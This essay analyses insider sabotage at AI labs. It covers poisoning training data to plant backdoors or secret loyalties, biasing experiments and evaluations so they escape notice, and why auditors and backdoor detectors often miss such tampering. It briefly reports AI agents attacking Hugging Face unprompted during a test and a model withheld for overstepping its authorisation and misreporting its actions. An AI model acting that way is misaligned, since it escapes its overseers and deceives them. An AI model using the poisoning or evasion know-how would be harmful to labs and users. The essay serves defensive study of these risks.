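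*Secretly Loyal AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that an attacker who gave Claude 4 Opus a secret loyalty would gain nothing valuable, because the model was not intelligent enough. Banerjee and Aarne likewise judge that current models lack the awareness, intelligence and initiative to scheme for anyone. Their point about initiative is harder to accept after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face although nobody had told them to. But those agents broke into a system during a test, which falls far short of secretly serving one person's interests for months.

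### What an insider adds

Outsiders can already poison the public text that labs collect for pre-training. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. According to Banerjee and Aarne, this let users bypass the model's safety rules. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27% of a typical training dataset. That is more than the 0.1% in the experiment by Hu and colleagues, so an attacker may not need an insider to plant a backdoor during pre-training.

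Outsiders can't be sure the attack will work, because they don't know whether the lab will collect their text, whether its filters will remove it, or whether later training will weaken the effect. An employee on the data team can find out much of this and may be able to add material after the filters have run. Reese and colleagues write that insiders' position "lowers barriers" to planting triggers and poisoning data.

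Insiders have a greater advantage in post-training, where most of the data is private and the datasets are smaller. The findings on the number of poisoned documents also make a small share of the data less reassuring. The average outside contractor for Anthropic produced a tiny fraction of all the exchanges, but still more than ten times the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment. This is a loose comparison, because a contractor's questions and ratings differ from documents that a model learns to imitate, and the company may have used only some of them for training. Still, a lab that judges the danger from one contractor by percentage alone could underestimate it.

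Access matters even more for the more visible harms. An outsider would have to break in or steal an employee's credentials before they could delete a checkpoint, slow the training software, spoil an internal experiment or replace the lab's model with a compromised copy trained elsewhere. Banerjee and Aarne find replacing the model more worrying than tampering with its weights directly. An insider also knows which run matters most and when a delay would do harm.

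There is little sign yet that anyone has used these advantages to subvert a major model. Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that tests of publicly shared models had found no coordinated attacks of this kind on widely used systems, and that most known cases were academic demonstrations or fairly simple attempts. They add that this does not guarantee safety. A backdoor that nobody has triggered would not appear in the public record, whether an insider or an outsider planted it.

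An insider runs a greater risk of being caught than an outsider who posts poisoned text on a public website. A lab can list the people who were able to change a dataset or training code, and the list may be short. The outsider could be anyone, and may live in a country that would not extradite them.

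## How could an insider falsify results or steer the research?

Engineers can notice a broken training run and start repairing it, but colleagues who don't know a result is false have no reason to stop relying on it. They may spend months on a method that doesn't work, drop one that does, or release a model they should have withheld. The harm grows as more decisions depend on the result, even if the insider does nothing further.

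An insider with enough authority can also change what a lab learns without falsifying anything, by deciding which projects get chips, staff and time. Experiments suggest that AI research is fairly easy to falsify, but the proven cases of falsification come from other fields.

### Experiments that decide which method to adopt

Labs usually test a new method on small models and adopt it for the large model if it does better than the alternatives. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured how often such tests identify the better option. They trained 1,050 models on 25 collections of text and compared the collections in pairs. In about 80% of pairs, the collection that gave better results at 150 million parameters also did so at 1 billion. The small test was wrong about one time in five without any tampering.

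A dishonest result can pass for one of these ordinary errors. Suppose a new method truly raises a model's test score by 1.0 point. Training runs with the same settings score differently because each starts from different random numbers and processes the data in a different order. Suppose the standard deviation of single-run scores, a measure of their typical spread, is 0.8 points. A researcher trains three models with the method and three without it, and the lab adopts the method if the first group scores more than 0.5 points higher on average.

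The measured gain then has a standard deviation of 0.8 × √(1/3 + 1/3), or about 0.65 points. The lab's threshold is 0.5 points, or 0.77 standard deviations, below the true gain. If the scores are normally distributed, the measured gain falls below the threshold 22% of the time, and the lab wrongly rejects the method.

If the researcher secretly biases the experiment against the method by 0.5 points, the average measured gain drops to 0.5. That is exactly the threshold, so the lab is equally likely to decide either way.

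| Evidence the lab uses | Average measured gain | Chance of wrongly rejecting the method |
|---|---|---|
| One honest experiment, three runs against three | 1.0 | 22% |
| One biased experiment of the same size | 0.5 | 50% |
| One biased and one honest experiment, averaged | 0.75 | 29% |
| Two honest experiments, averaged | 1.0 | 14% |
| One biased experiment, thirty runs against thirty | 0.5 | 50% |

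Extra runs by the same dishonest researcher do not help, because they average out the random variation but not the bias. An honest replication of equal size halves the bias and reduces the error to 29%, still twice what two honest experiments would give. The replication probably wouldn't expose the researcher either. Two honest experiments of this size would differ by more than 0.5 points about 59% of the time, so colleagues would have little reason to find the gap suspicious.

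The example's standard deviation of 0.8 points is realistic. Magnusson and colleagues found standard deviations as high as 2 points between repeated runs of their largest models, while *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports values from 0.03 to 0.56. A half-point bias would be obvious with the smallest of these deviations and undetectable with the largest. Comparing three runs against three is also more careful than much published work. *SPICE* (2026), which presents a method for training a model across many machines, reports only one run per configuration and notes that other recent studies do the same because repeated runs cost so much. With one run against one, the lab in the example would wrongly reject the method 33% of the time even without a saboteur.

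#### Good ideas that look bad, and bad ideas that look good

A saboteur can also apply the same bias in a method's favour. If a method has no effect, the lab in the example adopts it by chance 22% of the time, and a hidden bias of 0.5 points raises this to 50%. Adopting a useless method mostly wastes effort, though. To do real damage, a saboteur would have to promote a harmful method, which is more difficult. If the method lowers the score by 1.0 point, the lab would adopt it about 1% of the time after an unbiased test and about 6% of the time after one with the 0.5-point bias.

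Getting a good idea rejected is therefore easier than getting a harmful one adopted, at least in a lab that requires evidence of improvement before it changes anything. It is also less likely to be discovered, because a rejected method gets no second test unless someone insists on one or a competitor publishes the method. If the lab adopts a harmful method, the large training run tests it again, and engineers may trace the poor result back to it.

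A saboteur working for a rival would also have a reason to make good ideas look bad, since the rival could then adopt the rejected method. An ambitious employee who doesn't want to harm the lab is more likely to make a bad idea look good, because researchers get promotions and computing time for successful results. This kind of exaggeration is probably much more common, and the lab needs protection from it even if no employee is a saboteur.

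#### Has anyone done this?

No case of an insider falsifying results or steering research at an AI company is public, so the closest proven example comes from biology. In 2010 a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Michigan admitted spoiling a graduate student's cell cultures after hidden cameras filmed him in the laboratory. He said he had wanted to slow her down. The student had spent months doubting her own technique before she persuaded others that someone was interfering. The US Office of Research Integrity, which investigates misconduct in federally funded medical research, found that he had also tampered with materials so that false results would enter the research record. The damage stayed within one small laboratory, but the case shows that a trained scientist may sabotage a colleague's experiments over an ordinary rivalry.

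The best evidence from AI research is a staged test. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) had one expert carry out ten new AI safety projects honestly. The expert then repeated projects while secretly trying to change the main conclusion, producing 12 sabotaged versions. The expert was a stand-in for future AI systems that might sabotage research, so the test applies more directly to human insiders than to AI systems.

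Twenty-five auditors of varying experience then spent up to 90 minutes on each project they examined. They could read the complete record of files and commands, consult AI assistants and run their own experiments. Their suspicions were barely better than guesses. In random pairings of an audit of a sabotaged project with an audit of an honest one, the sabotaged project received the higher suspicion 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Auditors who faced a particular piece of sabotage fully identified it in only 17% of cases, and 16 of the 33 deliberate flaws went completely unidentified.

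In one respect, these results probably overstate what an insider could do, because the saboteur had already run each project honestly and knew which conclusion to overturn. Before six of the projects, Shenoy and colleagues asked researchers to predict the answers, and only about 40% of the predictions were fully correct. An insider who had to plan without knowing the honest result might push it in the wrong direction, or spoil an experiment that was going to fail anyway. One person also did all the sabotage, and a less skilled saboteur might be much less effective.

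In other respects, the auditors had an easier task than a manager who reads a colleague's results before a meeting. The auditors knew that half of the projects contained sabotage, and their only task was to look for it.

### Evaluations that decide whether to release a model

A false evaluation can put people outside the lab at risk, because a company may release a dangerous model if the tests make it look safe. Bell reports in *OpenAI fires researchers who 'mishandled sensitive information'* that OpenAI shelved the October 2026 release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after internal testing. The company's head of safety systems said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users accurately what it had done. An evaluator might have got the model released by softening those findings, or could have kept a safe model from release by exaggerating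 its faults.

Making a model look safe may take less effort than making it look dangerous. A test of dangerous abilities shows what a model did on one occasion, with the instructions and tools the evaluators gave it. Colleagues can examine a working cyberattack designed by a model, but a failure means either that the model lacks the ability or that the evaluators did not try hard enough to draw it out. Delaney and colleagues therefore warn that a safety argument based on a model's weakness must allow for later training and better tools. An evaluator who deliberately made a poor attempt would produce the same low score as an honest one who ran out of time.

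#### Llama 4

The best-known case of misleading test results at a major AI company is Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025. Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the "results were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, the team used different models for different benchmarks, so no single model earned all the published scores. LeCun said Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the company's whole generative AI organisation.

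LeCun is an imperfect source because he was leaving Meta after disagreements about its direction, and he has said he had almost nothing to do with its language models after the first Llama. If his account is right, the team wanted its product to look good, and nobody suggests that it was trying to hurt Meta. The episode is still evidence that people at a leading company can publish flattering numbers under competitive pressure, and that the consequences can extend well beyond the model.

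Outsiders found the problem with Llama 4 almost immediately because they could try the released model and compare it with the published claims. But few people outside a lab can repeat its internal test of whether a model would help someone build a weapon, since the test questions are sensitive.

#### Thirty-two years of false steel tests

A trusted tester can make a dangerous product look safe for decades, as a case from heavy industry shows. Elaine Thomas was the director of metallurgy at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, that supplied steel castings for US Navy submarines. From 1985 to 2017, she falsified strength and toughness tests for about half the steel the foundry made for the Navy, as KNKX (2022) reports. The steel went into parts for 30 submarines, according to the Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022). A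 court sentenced her to two and a half years in prison.

No evidence has emerged that the foundry's managers knew of the falsified results before May 2017, when a laboratory employee noticed altered test cards, according to the Kent Reporter's *Auburn woman pleads guilty to defrauding U.S. government*. The company later paid $10.9 million. The Navy spent $14 million and 50,000 engineering hours checking whether its submarines were safe, according to Fox News' *Washington woman who falsified test results on Navy sub parts*.

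Thomas told investigators that she had passed some of the steel because she thought the Navy's requirement to test it at minus 100 degrees Fahrenheit was stupid. An employee who evaluates AI models could reason the same way about a safety test that seems fussy or outdated, without opposing the company or wanting anyone to come to harm.

The analogy has limits. Steel tests follow a fixed standard and hardly change in thirty years, while labs rewrite their evaluations for almost every new model, so a dishonest evaluator would have to start again each time. Millions of people may also use a model within weeks of its release, and some will find faults that the evaluator concealed. But they might find them only by being harmed, whereas the Navy could inspect suspect submarine parts before a collision.

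### Reports to managers, auditors and governments

Managers usually read a summary of the tests, which can mislead them even if every number in it is correct. The writer might describe four tests that a model passed and leave out a fifth that it failed, or mention a serious warning only in an appendix. The writer could say afterwards that the fifth test was unreliable, and sometimes that would be true.

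Governments have begun to depend on such reports. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two laws on advanced AI, require large developers to describe how they manage the risks of using their models internally, and to report on those risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers asks for similar information. Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies explain every category of evidence they leave out, because a regulator otherwise can't tell a deliberate omission from a gap in the company's knowledge. They also recommend that each report include the strongest arguments against its own conclusions and a technical annex detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. An insider could still falsify the underlying results, but would find it harder to mislead regulators by leaving evidence out.

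An outside auditor may get much of its information from a few employees. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 along with two other safety researchers, wrote that he had been the company's main technical contact for METR during METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI accuses the three of mishandling sensitive information and denies firing them for raising safety concerns, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Nobody accuses Korbak of telling METR anything false. But a dishonest person in a similar position could decide which logs an auditor heard about and which questions reached the right engineer. A company could also limit what an auditor learns by replacing a frank contact with a more guarded one.

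False findings can influence people long before anyone checks them. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics doctoral student at MIT, published a paper about the effects of an AI tool on more than 1,000 researchers at an American company. According to the paper, teams with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. *Nature* and other outlets covered the findings. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper's withdrawal. According to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*, the university intervened because the paper was already shaping public debate, although it had not passed peer review.

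MIT did not publicly explain what was wrong with the data, and the case is only an analogy, since it involved a student writing about a company, not an insider misleading his employer. But the findings were precise and welcome, and many people wanted numbers on the subject. An internal report with the same qualities could persuade a lab's executives just as quickly, and outsiders would have no chance to question it.

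Claims about how a team achieved its results can be equally hard to check. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI alleged that one of Huawei's Pangu models derived from Qwen, a model from its competitor Alibaba. The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reports that Huawei's research division said it had developed the model independently. Inside Telecom's *Huawei Asserts AI Models' Domestic Following Whistleblower* reports that someone who claimed to work at Huawei then alleged on GitHub that the company had used other developers' models to catch up with its rivals. Nobody has proved either allegation, and an anonymous accuser could be an honest employee, a disgruntled one or a stranger. If a team passed off another company's model as its own, managers would overestimate its methods and might give it chips that a better team needed.

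### Steering research through management decisions

A research director can affect a lab's progress more than most saboteurs can, because she helps decide which questions matter, whom to hire, which results to re-examine and when to end a project. Suppose the experiments for a promising idea would take three months on 400 chips. If the director allocates only 100, they take a year. That nine-month delay is far longer than the days or weeks a lab would usually lose to a damaged training run, and it sets off no alarm because the other 300 chips are busy with other work.

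Insiders with authority over hiring, review or project closures can also do damage slowly. A director who hires weak researchers or drives out strong ones harms every project they would have worked on. A reviewer can keep asking for more experiments until the researchers lose interest. Closing a project may do the most lasting damage, because the team disperses and its unwritten knowledge is lost.

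#### The wartime manual

The *Simple Sabotage Field Manual* (1944), produced by the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the American wartime intelligence agency, was a guide to encouraging ordinary people in occupied Europe to hinder the German war effort. Much of it concerns physical damage, but it also describes a kind of sabotage that needs no tools and rests on "universal opportunities to make faulty decisions". According to the CIA's *The Art of Simple Sabotage* (2019), the OSS declassified parts of the manual during the war and spread them through pamphlets, radio broadcasts and personal contact.

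The advice for organisations resembles ordinary bad management. Staff should send every question to a large committee, insist on the proper channels and reopen decisions made at the last meeting. Managers should give important work to inefficient people, promote those who don't deserve it and hold conferences when there is more urgent work to do. Another suggestion is to "see that three people have to approve everything where one would do".

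Some of this advice describes good practice in an AI lab. Requiring a second person to approve sensitive changes, for example, is a standard protection against sabotage. The manual tells saboteurs to urge caution and to worry about whether a decision is proper, which a safety team is also supposed to do. Since the heads of several AI companies have called for a slower pace, an employee who asks for another month of tests before a release may be following company policy.

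The manual is evidence of what wartime planners thought would work, but it gives no measurements of how much obstruction slowed any office or factory. The planners expected results only if thousands of people took part. A single clerk who misfiles documents achieves very little. A research director at an AI lab may decide how hundreds of people spend their time, so one person in that job could have much more effect than the manual's scattered volunteers. She could also keep everybody working hard on the wrong things, an option the planners barely considered.

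#### Sabotage, bad judgement and disagreement

Even someone who suspected a research director of sabotage would struggle to prove it from her decisions. Most research ideas fail, so an experienced director closes many projects and is usually right to. Suppose she makes 20 such decisions a year and an honest director gets 70% of them right, or 14 on average. If she deliberately gets three wrong and judges the rest honestly, her average falls to about 12. But an honest director would get 12 or fewer right in about 23% of years. In practice, the lab couldn't even calculate her score without finishing the projects she closed to see whether they worked.

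An insider who steers research can give a plausible reason for each decision, such as a shortage of chips or mixed early results. To show that she was lying, an investigator would need evidence beyond the decision, such as a payment or a message in which she admitted it. No public case shows an insider at an AI company steering research for an outside party, but a successful attempt might look like nothing more than a series of poor choices.

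Leading researchers also disagree honestly about major questions. LeCun calls language models a "dead end" on the way to superintelligence, while the people Meta hired to run its new laboratory have based the company's effort on them. He also complained that Meta's product teams fell behind because they ignored his group's new ideas in favour of safe, proven ones. One side is probably wasting billions of dollars, but that doesn't make either side disloyal. A company that treated expensive mistakes as signs of sabotage would soon make its staff afraid to make decisions.

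A long dispute at Google shows that obstruction and honest criticism can look alike from outside. In June 2021, *Nature* published work led by Google researchers Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie, who reported that AI could arrange a computer chip's components faster and better than a human expert. Satrajit Chatterjee, a senior engineering manager whose job included evaluating the project, produced a competing paper in which simpler methods did better, according to Silicon UK's *Google Fires Senior Researcher In Latest AI Row*. Google fired him in March 2022.

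Goldie said that Chatterjee had harassed her and Mirhoseini for years by spreading misinformation about them. Chatterjee's lawyer denied this and said he had wanted openness about the science, as reported in the Inquirer's *Google faces internal battle over AI research on speeding chip design*. Patrick Madden, an academic chip design specialist who read both papers, partly supported the critics, saying the *Nature* paper lacked a good point of comparison. In July 2023 a California judge tentatively allowed Chatterjee's retaliation claim to proceed, according to The Star's *Fired Google AI engineer's whistleblower lawsuit moves ahead* (2023). The ruling meant only that he had stated an adequate case, and did not settle who was right about the chips.

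Google's managers had to decide whether Chatterjee was undermining good work or exposing an inflated claim. They had both papers, the code and access to everyone involved. Most labs would have far less information when a director quietly closes a project. Specialists were still arguing about the merits of Google's method years later.

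## How can a lab tell sabotage from ordinary failure?

A single failure almost never shows that somebody sabotaged an experiment, because large training runs break down several times a day from ordinary faults. Engineers can learn more from repeated failures, especially if the failures stop when the lab changes the machines, code or people involved. Even then, investigators usually trace the failures to an altered file or an employee's computer account before they identify the culprit, and a lab that stops investigating at that point may accuse the wrong person.

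### How often training fails by itself

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's training run for its largest Llama 3 model, which used about 16,000 chips, stopped 466 times in 54 days. Staff had planned 47 of these stops, for example to update software. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Meta blamed confirmed or suspected hardware faults for about 78% of the unexpected stops and software bugs for 54 of them, an average of one a day.

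Newer runs use more chips and fail more often. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 chips that had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. The paper estimates that at 100,000 chips, something would fail every 18 minutes. A restart at that size takes up to 10 minutes, so the run would spend more than half its time recovering. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware problems almost every week in a run that used only 480 chips.

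Engineers also routinely stop runs on purpose. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports about 55,000 incidents across 778,135 training jobs in three months. In 17% of these incidents, engineers had halted a job to change its code or data. One job on 1,000 chips went through 28 runs in ten days. An employee who stops a colleague's run may therefore have an ordinary reason.

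If a saboteur had caused one extra software failure during Meta's 54 days, an engineer picking one at random would have had a 1 in 55 chance of choosing the deliberate one. The engineer would probably not look for it anyway. ByteDance's system removes whole groups of suspect machines without establishing exactly what went wrong, because thousands of other chips sit idle during a diagnosis. This saves money, but the company never learns the cause of some failures.

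Published failure tables don't rule out sabotage. In a 32,000-chip job, Meta listed the cause of only 7 of 678 interruptions as unknown. But its categories identify the part that failed, such as memory, a network cable or the software. "Software bug" covers any fault in the code, deliberate or accidental.

### Faults that don't stop the run

A hardware fault can make a chip produce a wrong answer without stopping or reporting an error, which is called silent data corruption. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites a Google estimate that this happened every week or two while the company trained its Gemini models. Heavy training loads can also expose defects that factory tests missed.

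Engineers find these faults slowly. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from silent corruption and other numerical errors to seven servers, and the investigations took several hours to several days. In one case, the values of 32 neighbouring parameters, out of 2 trillion, suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. Someone who saw only the weights might have concluded that an employee had edited them. At ByteDance, engineers needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find the machines behind one such error.

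A run can also slow down for innocent reasons. *MCCL* (2026) describes "gray failures", in which a part keeps working but slows the whole run for thousands of training steps. Llama 3's training speed varied by 1–2% over the day because the midday heat affected the chips. A saboteur who slowed a run by 3% would cause a loss only slightly larger than that daily variation.

Bugs in code often produce the same symptoms as broken machines. Wan and colleagues examined one month of incidents in ByteDance's largest jobs. Of 62 cases in which a program tried to use memory it shouldn't, 41 came from engineers' code and 21 from the equipment or its supporting software. When jobs froze, equipment was the more common cause, with 21 cases compared with 5 from code. The two are particularly hard to tell apart when a job fails just after a restart with new code.

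### What a pattern can add

Investigators can rarely be sure from a single training fault that a person caused it, whereas a hidden recorder, like the one OpenAI's staff found behind a television, is plainly someone's work. They therefore have to look at how several faults relate to one another.

Timing is the easiest thing to check. If a fault begins just after somebody changes the code, engineers can restore the old version and see whether the fault goes away. ByteDance's system does this automatically because the company expects its engineers to make mistakes. If the fault disappears, the lab knows which change to examine and who wrote it. But engineers change the code throughout a months-long run, so many unrelated hardware failures will also happen soon after a change.

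When one person wrote many of the faulty changes, a lab can compare their share of those changes with their share of all changes. An engineer who writes 40% of the changes to a system will write roughly 40% of its bugs, and perhaps more if she takes on the hardest work, so that share isn't evidence of sabotage. A 40% share of the bugs would deserve a closer look if it came from somebody who writes 2% of the changes.

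Failures may also cluster in one person's experiments, which looks suspicious but can happen by chance. Suppose a team of ten researchers has 12 failed experiments in a month, and each failure is equally likely to hit any of them. The chance that somebody suffers at least half of the failures is about 0.5%, so a company with 200 such teams should expect it to happen in about one team every month. Real failures are less evenly spread, because some researchers try riskier ideas or use less reliable machines.

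A persistent pattern of failures is harder to explain as an accident. Gartrell's *UC Berkeley professor installed secret camera* reports that computer failures in one university department caused $46,855 of damage over several years, and nearly all of them seemed to affect the same doctoral student. A professor hid a camera in a laptop and pointed it at the student's computer. Police allege that it filmed another doctoral student damaging the machine. The professor was right to treat the pattern as a reason to collect better evidence instead of accusing someone based on the pattern alone.

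Perhaps the most telling sign of sabotage is a fault that changes in response to repairs. An ordinary bug stays fixed once an engineer corrects it. If a new fault appears in the same person's work after each repair, someone may be watching the repairs and introducing the faults deliberately.

### Vipul Bhrigu and the spoiled cell cultures

Heather Ames, a graduate student at the University of Michigan, at first seemed to be making mistakes while a colleague, Vipul Bhrigu, was spoiling her cell cultures. According to Scientific American's *Lab Sabotage*, someone had swapped the lids on her dishes of cells, and her western blots, a common test for proteins, contained extra antibodies. *Two counts of misconduct* (Waters and Grant, 2011) reports that new errors appeared as she corrected the old ones.

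Ames then repeated her experiments in her boyfriend's laboratory, where they worked. This was a good control because she used the same skills and methods in both places, so faulty technique should have made the experiments fail there too. A bad batch of supplies in her own laboratory could still have explained the difference, but it was an unlikely reason for a flask of growth medium to reek of alcohol.

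On February 28, 2010, Ames emailed the head of her laboratory, Theodora Ross, and showed her the flask. Ross (2011) told a public meeting of a US biosecurity advisory board that she consulted ten professors that Sunday. They told her to relax, saying that experiments often fail and that Ames was probably sabotaging her own experiments to have an excuse. Ross found this plausible, partly because the alcohol was such an obvious method.

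University officials agreed that Ames was a likely culprit and wanted her to see a therapist. The therapist could not decide whether she was responsible. Meanwhile, somebody kept adding alcohol to her cultures. The police took the case reluctantly. Their detective also considered Ames the main suspect and gave her a lie-detector test, which she passed. Ross began to wonder whether she herself was unconsciously contaminating the cultures.

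The investigators then hid cameras in three parts of the laboratory. On April 22 they had footage of Bhrigu, a postdoctoral researcher Ross had hired a year before, taking a spray bottle of ethanol to the refrigerator where Ames kept her cultures and rummaging inside for 45 seconds. The footage didn't show what he was doing there, so it left some room for doubt. Bhrigu denied any involvement until the police told him about the recording, then confessed.

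Accounts differ on whether anyone had suspected Bhrigu. Waters and Grant write that Ames had accused him. Ross says that Ames named no suspect when she first reported the tampering, and that Bhrigu was the only lab member nobody suspected. Ross remembered him as cooperative, passionate and friendly.

Bhrigu pleaded guilty in June 2010 to malicious destruction of property, a misdemeanour. A judge sentenced him to six months' probation and more than $9,500 in fines and costs, according to *Former cancer researcher at U-M sentenced for sabotaging student's work* (2010). He also had to repay $30,000, which Ross's team calculated from tuition, materials and salaries for the months of sabotage. The Federal Register's *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2011) reports that he tampered with materials for five protein experiments and switched the labels on four dishes. The government barred him from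 federal contracts for three years.

The professors started reasonably, since most failed experiments have innocent causes, but they should have tested their explanation before settling on it. Ames's work in the other laboratory and the cameras could each help show whether Ames was causing the failures or someone else was sabotaging the experiments. Another professor's opinion could not. Ross concluded that the person under suspicion is usually innocent, based on her own case and what people with similar experiences had told her. Her warning is sensible, but she did not measure how often suspects are innocent.

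### What records and repeated runs can show

AI researchers have some advantages over biologists in an investigation like this, because they can copy code and data exactly and their computers can record every change. A provenance record is a protected record of who made or changed data, code or a model, and when. Banerjee and Aarne recommend logs that nobody can alter, and records of what data a lab used and where it came from.

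A good provenance record can show that a particular account changed a particular file before the trouble began. It can also clear employees who never had access to the file. But the account's owner may not have made the change. A colleague used Linwei Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was in China, and somebody could use another person's login in the same way. If an AI agent wrote the faulty code under an employee's account, the employee may have asked for the fault, overlooked it or never read the code.

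Rerunning a trusted version of the code, data and model on other machines and comparing the results helps engineers separate broken machines from bad code. Salpekar and colleagues had to turn off several features that speed up training to make it exactly repeatable on a single server. The same inputs then always produced the same checkpoint, so any server whose checkpoint differed from the rest was probably faulty.

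If the fault appears on every machine, it must be in the code, the data or the settings. Engineers can then restore earlier versions until the fault disappears. At ByteDance, engineers sometimes rerun a few training steps after changing the code and check that the model's errors exactly match those from before the change. This works for a change that should only make training faster, but not for one meant to alter what the model learns, because the results should then differ.

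A rerun doesn't have to be expensive. Repeating one day of the $28.8 million run in the earlier example would cost $480,000. But a short rerun can miss damage that builds up slowly, and it will repeat any damage already in the trusted version. It also can't establish intent, since a bug produces the same results whether it was accidental or deliberate.

Independent replication is a better test of a suspicious finding. Another researcher repeats the experiment with code and data that the first researcher could not have altered, much as Ames moved her work beyond Bhrigu's reach. If both researchers use the same software, a fault in it can lead them to the same wrong answer. If their results disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which one or whether anyone was dishonest. Random variation between small experiments can also produce a disagreement.

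Reading a project's files takes less effort than repeating the work, but it doesn't reliably reveal sabotage. In the audits by Shenoy and colleagues, people with complete records of sabotaged projects did barely better than chance. Redwood Research's *Research sabotage in ML codebases* describes a newer test on nine research projects, in which neither AI models nor people with AI assistance reliably caught the sabotage.

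### Can inspectors find a backdoor in the finished model?

A lab that can't reconstruct what happened during training might inspect the model itself. TrojAI, an IARPA programme on hidden backdoors that began in 2020, compared many ways of doing this. Its final report, by Reese and colleagues, identifies two main approaches.

The first is weight analysis, in which inspectors look for statistical oddities in the model's parameters without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when inspectors have similar models to compare. In large, complex models, a backdoor changes the overall statistics so little that the method is much less effective.

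The second approach, trigger inversion, works backwards to find an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It needs far more computing power, but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew. The report's summary gives no overall detection rate for either method. A single rate would be of limited use anyway, because detectors built for image recognition often failed on language models and took the teams a lot of work to adapt.

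Backdoors were hardest to detect in language models. The cue that triggers one can be any of an enormous number of phrases, or something more abstract, such as a topic or the context of a conversation. Reese and colleagues conclude that these possibilities make traditional detection "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for today's largest models. An inspection that finds no backdoor in such a model is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

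Finding a cue doesn't prove sabotage either. TrojAI's researchers found that models often develop "natural" trojans by learning misleading shortcuts. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass, for example, may treat grass as a sign of a cow. An attacker could exploit some of these flaws as if someone had planted them. An inspector who spotted one would know the model was vulnerable, but would still need evidence from the training data or the code to show that a person was responsible.

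The TrojAI programme concentrated on organisations that receive a finished model and often can't see how the supplier trained it. An AI lab investigating its own model has more evidence, including the training data, the earlier checkpoints and the names of everyone who worked on them. Lamerton and Roger's experiment with models loyal to a politician suggests that access to the training data helps, since an AI monitor could pick out poisoned examples when it read the data. A lab that keeps good records may therefore learn more by examining how it made the model than by examining the model itself.

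### Why a good test flags mostly innocent people

A lab could look for employees who behave like saboteurs instead of starting with a suspicious event. It might use software that searches employees' accounts for unusual activity. Saboteurs are so rare that even a very accurate test would produce mostly false alarms, as would a search based on nationality.

Imagine a company with 5,000 staff, five of whom are malicious insiders. A test catches 90% of the insiders and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. On average it will catch 4.5 insiders and flag about 50 innocent people, so only about one flag in 12 will be correct. If there were only one insider, about one flag in 57 would be correct.

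If the lab adds a second, independent test of the same quality and acts only on people whom both tests flag, the expected number of innocent people flagged falls from 50 to 0.5. About 89% of the remaining flags are then correct. However, the lab misses more insiders, since both tests catch a given insider only 81% of the time.

| What the lab does | Insiders flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
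|---|---|---|---|
| One test on 5,000 staff, five of them malicious | 4.5 | 50 | 8% |
| One test on 5,000 staff, one of them malicious | 0.9 | 50 | 2% |
| Two independent tests, five malicious | 4.05 | 0.5 | 89% |
| Two tests, but the second repeats a fifth of the first one's false alarms | 4.05 | 10 | 29% |
| One test on the 20 people who could have made a known malicious change | 0.9 | 0.2 | 83% |

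In practice, two tests are seldom independent, because the same innocent fact can set off both. An engineer with a newborn may log in at three in the morning and snap at her colleagues. Software would flag the hours and a manager would report the temper, so the lab would seem to have two separate warnings. A second investigator who knows about the first flag may also read doubtful evidence as support for it. If the second test wrongly flags even a fifth of the people whom the first wrongly flagged, fewer than a third of the remaining flags are correct.

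Ten professors, the university's officials and a detective all thought Ames might be sabotaging her own experiments. Their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because most of them had heard the same story from Ross and relied on the same belief that students make excuses for failed experiments.

The last row of the table assumes that a lab has already established that somebody deliberately corrupted a file, and that its records show only 20 people could have done it. About 83% of the same test's flags would then be correct, and the rest, roughly one in six, would point to innocent people. The test is no more accurate than before, but one person in 20 is now guilty instead of one in 1,000. It is therefore much safer to investigate people after finding evidence of tampering than to search the whole workforce for suspects.

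The numbers in these examples are invented, and the 90% and 1% are generous. Nobody has published comparable figures for a test of AI researchers.

#### What a false accusation costs

Clearing fifty false alarms at 40 hours each would take 2,000 hours, or about a year's work for one investigator. The harm to the people under suspicion may be much greater. A lab might suspend their access during the inquiry, which would halt their research, and their colleagues would notice that something was wrong. A researcher on a work visa who loses her job over a mistaken accusation may have to leave the country.

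Suspecting the wrong person also gives the real saboteur more time. After Ames reported the tampering, the people she had turned to suspected her, while Bhrigu went on spoiling cultures. He confessed almost eight weeks after her email. Ross kept the suspicion from Ames and limited the inquiry to a few people, which probably reduced the harm, but the case still distracted her for close to a year.

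Investigating an honest mistake as sabotage may do the most harm through its effect on other employees. Engineers usually find bugs faster when the person who made the change says so at once. Employees who have seen a colleague investigated this way have a reason to keep quiet about their own mistakes, which makes it even harder for the lab to tell which failures were accidents.

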